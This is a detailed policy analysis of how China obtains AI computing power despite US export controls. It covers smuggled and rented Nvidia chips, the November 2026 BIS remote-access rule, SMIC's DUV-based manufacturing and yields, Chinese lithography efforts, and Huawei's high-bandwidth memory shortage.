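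C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, relied on documents rather than assumptions about detection. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, in South-east Asian trade data. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

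At about $30,000 a chip, these records cover some 500 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the number in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it searched only six months of government records for purchases by Chinese institutions. Its findings are good evidence that the trade continued through 2025 and into 2026, but they don't show how big it is. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

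Smuggled chips may also be less useful than one would expect from their number. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether other engineers can keep large clusters of them running.

None of these estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI considers it unclear how smuggling will change, but says the disruption of several large operations may help reduce it. Looser rules on legal sales could also weaken the incentive to smuggle. Prices for H200 servers in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, which could reflect a smaller supply of smuggled chips or stronger demand.

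### Why rented chips escaped the rules

A company that rents chips in a data centre sends its programs and data there over the internet, and the data centre runs them and returns the results. US export controls apply when someone ships a controlled item to another country or transfers it to a new party. A customer logging in from Beijing does neither, because the chips stay in the data centre.

Since October 2023 the rules had also covered chips delivered to Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese company could not easily own restricted chips in Malaysia. It could still rent them from a Malaysian, Singaporean or American owner, as long as this broke no separate restriction on the user or the use.

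Megaspeed's business shows how close smuggling and renting can be. The company rents computing power in South-east Asia to Chinese customers, which was generally legal, but investigators are examining whether it also let chips go to China. Speedmatrix, one of the firms blacklisted with it, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are in another such data centre, they should be counted as rented, and Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips would shrink by more than a third.

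In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide supply of chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that depended on a country's tier. It also introduced controls on the weights of some advanced AI models. Nvidia strongly opposed it, and American allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but no replacement appeared for eighteen months. AsiaOne reported that in that time billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

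The House of Representatives passed a bill, introduced by Republican congressman Michael Lawler, to extend export controls to remote access. In January 2026 BIS published conditions in the Federal Register for H200 sales to China, which require buyers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This requirement does not cover the far larger number of chips in data centres outside China.

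### How much computing power China rents

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can access computing power abroad equal to about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is its largest estimate for any source of Chinese compute and, by its own account, the least certain.

ChinaTalk added up ranges for individual projects. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Alibaba's and Tencent's projects across South-east Asia are also uncertain. For a few sites, such as one used by the Chinese company INF Tech, the number of chips is known. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

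That multiplier is a guess, like Epoch AI's detection rate. The range around the result is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk considers rentals harder to estimate than smuggling, yet the top of the rental range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for ChinaTalk's smuggling range. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would say. Even less is known about the smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

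A total of this size is still plausible. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. If these are the same mix of models as the missing ones, they amount to roughly 190,000 H100 equivalents, so one supplier would account for almost a fifth of ChinaTalk's median. Some of those chips may serve non-Chinese customers.

Chinese companies have used data centres in Thailand and Malaysia to train AI models, according to AsiaOne. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre. But this delay matters little, because the chips constantly exchange results inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send the training data beforehand and check on progress. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader commented on ChinaTalk's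 article.

Rented chips are often newer than smuggled ones, the owner maintains them, and the supplier can buy more from Nvidia openly. But a Chinese company can lose access to rented chips when Washington changes its rules, while smuggled chips already in China keep working.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an order by President Trump. BIS did not write the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a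 case, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

Renting out chips is not itself an export, so the main provision attaches conditions to the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after receiving its chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

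The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work together as a single system. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. On that many chips, the training run that takes 17 days on 10,000 H100s would take more than seven months. A small company or research group could rent what it needs below the limit, but a leading Chinese laboratory could not train a large model competitively on one such allotment.

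BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption matters a great deal for the largest renters, such as ByteDance, which runs one of the world's biggest recommender systems and also trains language models. Both can use the same kinds of chip, so to apply the exemption, a data centre operator would have to know what its customer is running, and BIS would have to be able to check.

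Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is weaker against operators that do not expect to buy Nvidia's next chips. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge how far the rule applies to chips they already own.

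A second provision targets smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this country requirement, but not from other licence requirements, if the supplier reports them. Oracle, for example, could receive chips in Johor without a country licence but would apparently still need permission to use them for ByteDance's language models. BIS also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

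The rule also gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a customer is exempt from the controls, and it formally repeals the AI diffusion rule, which BIS had never enforced. The new rule is narrower than the diffusion rule because most countries no longer face the prospect of a general licence requirement, but a data centre almost anywhere may need a licence if it serves enough Chinese demand.

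Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expected the rule to affect China far more than blacklisting a single company would. That seems right if BIS refuses most applications, because rentals are probably a larger source of computing power than smuggling. How BIS will use its discretion is unclear, since the administration that issued the rule also approved H200 sales, and Trump has described his officials as divided between friendship with China and a "blowup".

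### Responses from Beijing, Nvidia and the host countries

The Chinese government objected the next day, two days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

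Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Lenders reacted to the Megaspeed affair before the rule appeared. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in the country had stalled by 13 November, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) notes that projects that depend on Chinese customers are the most exposed.

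The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister told data centres to comply, and the government is investigating whether companies re-exported chips from Malaysia. It also asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Singapore was still reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

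On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited that cooperation, telling parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar restrictions on investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the American condition required chips made in Malaysia by American firms to go only to the United States. The main provisions of the November rule instead concern chips arriving at data centres, so it is unclear how far his objection applies to them. BIS can enforce its rule against suppliers without Malaysia's consent, but inspections in Malaysia would be much harder without it.

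Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that American lawmakers are trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Separate Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after sale and let Congress review licences for China. This administration repealed the diffusion rule on its own, but a later one could not do the same to limits on remote access if Congress wrote them into law.

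## Making advanced chips without the best lithography machines

The United States has little control over the chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer, so it restricts the machines used to make them. The October 2022 rules target factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, but SMIC was already making more advanced chips than that by mid-2022 and has kept advancing with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Its best process now packs transistors about half as densely as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

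### What each kind of machine can print

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print depends mainly on its light and its optics. ASML gives the rule, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ represents the rest of the process, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and cannot fall below 0.25.

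The best DUV machines project 193 nm light through a layer of water, which raises the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The formula then gives a limit of 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. ASML's *Light and lasers* lists 38 nm for real machines. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33, but their 13.5 nm wavelength brings the limit down to about 10 nm. In practice they print 13 nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

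A feature here means a single line, and each line needs a gap of similar width beside it. DUV can therefore print lines with a pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, as small as about 76 nm in one exposure. The wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured this in a cross-section of a Huawei phone chip with an electron microscope. An EUV machine could in principle print such wires in one exposure, because its minimum pitch is about 26 nm.

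SMIC makes advanced chips with DUV machines by using multiple patterning. It prints widely spaced lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin lines in place of each one. This halves the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, and repeating the steps halves it again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints the pattern for its transistor fins at a pitch of 128 nm and divides it by four to get 32 nm. The factory also has to expose the layer again to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

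Each round of pitch halving adds masks, coating and etching, and the successive patterns must line up to within a few nanometres. Wafers spend longer in the lithography machines, so each machine processes fewer of them, and every extra step adds a risk of ruining a die. TSMC's older N6 process achieves almost the same density as N+3 with its tightest wires at a pitch of about 40 nm, which needs only one round of halving.

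### Why large dies are the hardest to make

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the share of working dies, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of the die. The average die has D × A defects, and the exponential gives the probability that a die has none.

Epoch AI's example assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. Solving 0.70 = exp(−D × 1.37) gives a defect density, D, of about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of exp(−0.26 × 8), or about 12 per cent. The table applies the same formula to Huawei's Ascend AI chips and adds a column for a factory with half as many defects.

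| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% | 84% |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | about 400 | 35% | 59% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | about 665 | 18% | 42% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 35% |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank its dies between the 910C of 2025 and the 950 of 2026 to improve yield. The smaller die reduces the computing power of each chip, but on these assumptions it doubles the share of each wafer that becomes working chips.

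The 70 per cent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of SMIC's output, and the formula underestimates the share of AI chips that are usable. Designers build in spare circuits so that they can switch off faulty ones and still sell the chip. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* calls this practice near universal for advanced chips. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies intact than if they were scattered randomly.

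### SMIC from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC had made on its 7 nm-class N+2 process. It was the first phone chip made on a Chinese process of that class, and N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The chip was still a step back for Huawei, because TSMC had made the previous Kirin at 5 nm.

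Two more Kirin chips followed on N+2, and the Kirin 9030 followed on N+3 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from a teardown and found it far less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner published figures for N+3's density. N+2's density can be estimated from their measurements of its cells.

| Process | Millions of transistors per mm² |
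|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 (2023) | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 (2025) | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | 224 |

Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one over SMIC through 2030, as both companies move to denser processes. The figures for N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could do without EUV. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and N+5 would require SMIC to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which it has never done in production. Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking logic dies.

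Density also makes N+3 look somewhat better than it is. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. The gap comes partly from Huawei's designs and partly from the process. In a data centre with thousands of chips, the extra power becomes a large cost.

The best-known capacity estimate comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis. It forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. SMIC does not publish numbers to check them against.

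SMIC's yields are even less certain. Patel and colleagues call its 7 nm yields poor. A TechInsights analyst expects "significant yield challenges" at N+3 because its wires are tightly packed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. Neither gives a percentage, though output depends heavily on yield. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. A wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, so at 45,000 wafers a month, making even 20 million good dies a year would require a yield of 46 per cent. At the 18 per cent yield in the table above, SMIC would make fewer than 8 million.

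In 2025 SMIC gave only a small part of this capacity to Ascend chips. Phone chips were better business, because more of them work.

### Foreign machines and the allied controls

According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC developed its N+3 process with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. The Netherlands restricts sales of some advanced DUV machines, but Patel and colleagues report that ASML could still ship an older immersion model, the NXT:1980, to China, including to certain SMIC plants. They consider this model fully capable of making 7 nm-class chips.

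Dutch and Japanese export controls often lag behind American ones. Washington usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its own equipment rules on the understanding that their governments will impose their own controls. Those governments often do so about six months later, or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of machines, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery while their American competitors are barred from those sales. In 2025 several major toolmakers earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China. Neither ally had matched the American controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool could still reach China through a third country.

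Some American tools have also reached China illegally. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, agreed to pay the legal maximum of $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

Stockpiled machines wear out, so restrictions on servicing matter as much as restrictions on sales. According to ASML, laser pulses warm a lithography machine's optics, and thousands of small actuators must constantly correct the distortion. Such machines need spare parts, software updates and trained engineers. American companies had to stop servicing some equipment in China after the 2023 restrictions. The Chinese toolmaker Naura then developed replacements for worn parts that hold the wafer in place in machines from the American company Lam Research,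 according to a Reuters report in GDN Online.

Some members of Congress want to close both gaps with the MATCH Act. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls with Washington's, and it covers immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*, 2026). Allies that refused would face American controls on their own tools (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). Banning new sales would slow the growth of Chinese capacity, and banning servicing could shrink existing capacity.

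The Dutch government strongly opposes the MATCH Act. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and his foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026.

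### Chinese toolmakers, step by step

The Chinese government has made chipmakers buy more Chinese equipment. Reuters reported on 30 December 2025 that companies seeking approval to build or expand a fab must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese (*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, Daily Sabah, 2025). The government has not published the rule, which three people described to Reuters. Officials typically reject plans that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not yet fully available. The rule therefore most affects older nodes, where factories could still have bought foreign machines.

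Progress differs widely between the steps of chipmaking. Reuters' reporting gives this picture:

| Step | Position of Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|
| Cleaning wafers and removing the light-sensitive coating | About 50 per cent self-sufficient by late 2025 |
| Etching | Naura's tools in use at 14 nm, and on trial at SMIC's 7 nm line in late 2025 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | About 5 machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 |
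| EUV lithography | A prototype that produces light but no working chips |

State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth only 850 million yuan (about $120 million) in total. A single immersion machine from ASML costs tens of millions of dollars, but these orders averaged less than $300,000, so most must have been for parts or much simpler equipment.

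In July 2026, a source told Reuters that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the first machines should go to SMIC, fellow chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT within the year. Aishengna has absorbed teams from two older Chinese lithography firms. Its machine needs more testing and remains far behind ASML's, but it would give the chipmakers a fallback if the Netherlands cut off sales or servicing.

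A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV only in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That article prematurely treats the forecast as refuted. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that a factory needs machines that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, and nobody has yet shown that Aishengna's do.

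### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers working under fake names built it, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). They took parts from older ASML machines available on second-hand markets. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

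An EUV machine must both generate EUV light and steer it. ASML's machines generate the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Because almost every material absorbs EUV light, the machines steer it in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML's supplier Zeiss polishes these mirrors to within less than the thickness of an atom. The Shenzhen machine generates EUV light, but its builders have struggled to match Western optics, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*.

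In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, also presented an EUV light source, with an output of 15 watts and, by its own account, 90 per cent Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines run at 250 watts or more, so a machine using the 15-watt source would take about seventeen times as long to expose each wafer, other things being equal.

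According to Asia Times, the Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within the next decade. These forecasts are partly compatible, since a prototype could produce a few chips years before a factory could rely on such machines. Epoch AI assumes that SMIC will lack advanced lithography until at least 2030.

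### Huawei's own factories

SMIC is no longer the only important company in Chinese chipmaking. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs a network of fabs through affiliated companies, some of them outside the export controls. By their estimate, Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

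Epoch AI still expects the Ascend 950 to depend mainly on SMIC, so reports that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026 look premature. But Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group. If several manufacturers can run the same process, blacklisting one of them will achieve less.

### The Ascend dies that TSMC made

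Until 2026, Huawei's Ascend chip output was a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make, because TSMC had made many of the dies in Taiwan. US rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs since 2020, but Huawei obtained the dies through intermediaries.

In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found a die made by TSMC. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reports that the die matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nm or below that were suitable for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Sophgo denies any connection with Huawei and says it gave TSMC evidence of this, according to heise online's *TSMC faces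 billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies to this design. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth about $500 million. The reported fine of $1 billion or more would be consistent with that estimate, since the maximum penalty for Applied Materials was twice the value of its shipments.

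Either count is large compared with what Huawei sold. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each. They expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips would require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered both years without any from SMIC. If the stock was 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply about half a million. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so part of the TSMC stock was left over for 2026.

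The Ascend 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.07 million of them in 2026. At the yields in the table above, SMIC would get about 50 good dies from each wafer and, allowing for packaging losses, would need roughly 4,500 wafers a month to make that many chips. That is less than a tenth of its estimated capacity at 7 nm and below. Even with poor yields, SMIC could make dies for far more Ascend chips than Huawei can equip with high-bandwidth memory.

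## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Since 2025, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has limited Huawei's output of Ascend chips more than the supply of processor dies has. Most of the HBM Huawei used came from South Korea. The United States cut off legal sales at the end of 2024, and Huawei then drew on a stockpile that should be gone by the end of 2026. Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce a replacement.

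### What the stacks do

Ordinary computer memory exchanges data with the processor through a circuit board. HBM and the processor sit on an interposer, a shared base usually made of silicon, and exchange data through its thousands of tiny wires. Together these wires carry far more data per second than a circuit board can.

An AI model answers a request in two stages, and the second depends much more on memory speed. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together, so it uses each weight it reads from memory for every token. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and memory speed often limits how fast it can do this.

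Huawei sells its Ascend 950 in two versions that have the same processor dies but different memory. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a single user, simple arithmetic gives:

| | Ascend 950PR (1.6 terabytes per second) | Ascend 950DT (4 terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights once | 0.04 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
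| Time to do the arithmetic for the prompt | 0.28 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| Fastest possible decoding | 23 tokens per second | 57 tokens per second |

The slower memory barely affects prefill, because the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. In decode it cuts the speed by more than half.

HBM is hard to make because the factory has to stack layers of finished DRAM and connect them. It etches deep holes through the silicon, fills them with copper to carry signals and power between layers, and grinds the wafers down to about 50 micrometres. It then cuts out the fragile dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of success, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work and 54 per cent of twelve-layer stacks. The packaging plant then has to attach several stacks to one processor, and a failure at this step can waste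 all of them.

### The December 2024 control and the stockpile

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues write that the controls covered anything more advanced than HBM2E, which means HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. But the controls probably covered HBM2E too, since Epoch AI describes the Samsung memory in China's stockpile as largely HBM2E, and buyers would have had little reason to rush to buy it if it was going to stay legal.

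Chinese buyers rushed to get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the restrictions took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks obtained by China, including 11.4 million supplied directly by Samsung. Samsung sent seven million of those to China in the month between the announcement and the deadline. It had HBM to sell because it had failed to become a supplier for Western AI chips, and the American government and the press had signalled the restrictions for months.

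An Ascend 910C carries 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Thirteen million stacks would therefore supply about 1.6 million chips, or 1.3 million if a fifth of them fail during packaging. Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Converted into stacks, with packaging losses included, its calculation is:

| | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's assumed share (80 per cent of 13 million) | 10.4 |
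| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | −1.5 |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | −6.1 |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 |

That is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, and it assumes Huawei will use all of it in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei's 80 per cent share is a guess, and changing it by ten percentage points would change the remainder by 130,000 chips.

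The evidence that memory limited Huawei's output is stronger than the evidence for exactly when it ran out. Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2025 SMIC would make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would ship only 805,000 chips because it lacked the HBM for more. They also report that in trade talks that year Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

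They estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The first figure is a ceiling because, at two dies per chip and the same packaging losses, it would take SMIC's entire forecast capacity at 7 nm and below, even at a yield of 22 per cent. SMIC also has to make phone chips and other customers' AI chips. But even a fifth of that would be more than three times the number Chinese HBM could support.

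### Two memories for one chip

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage, with two versions so that it can save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. The 950PR, meant for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of slower memory. The 950DT, meant for decode and training, has up to 144 gigabytes of fast memory.

Huawei says both memories, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, are HBM of its own design, but it has not explained who makes them or where, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, though it says the memory could instead be a custom hybrid. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies for HBM. The 950PR also has only half the memory speed of the older 910C. Huawei was already mass-producing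 the 950PR in early 2026, when China made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

This gives the following estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 by source of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

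The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". Epoch AI based it on the unusually high revenue of two distributors that allegedly sold restricted Samsung HBM to China, which it converted into gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. Still, the table shows how Huawei could nearly double its output in a year when HBM was running out, since half of the chips use no HBM.

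Those chips are a partial substitute. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for the leading language models, both for serving them at scale and for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates large numbers of answers. Operators can pass a prompt from a 950PR to a 950DT after prefill, but they need enough 950DTs to generate the answers. Huawei's published plans to 2029 show no further move away from fast memory.

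### CXMT and XMC

China's main hope for HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, with 10 per cent of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It has hired engineers from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, and in 2024 it stockpiled years' worth of chipmaking tools. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues complained that CXMT was still not on the Entity List. CXMT could buy the tools for etching and filling the vertical holes from Japan, and replace the restricted stacking machines with older ones run more slowly. Chinese packaging firms such as JCET were also developing the stacking steps.

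Epoch AI uses these SemiAnalysis estimates of the wafers that CXMT will start each month for HBM:

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

It assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, will make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other chip designers compete for it.

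A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip. Chips completed in 2026 therefore depend on wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was running far fewer than 30,000 a month. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM is a quarter of what it would be without adjusting for this lag and for the gradual increase in wafer production within each year.

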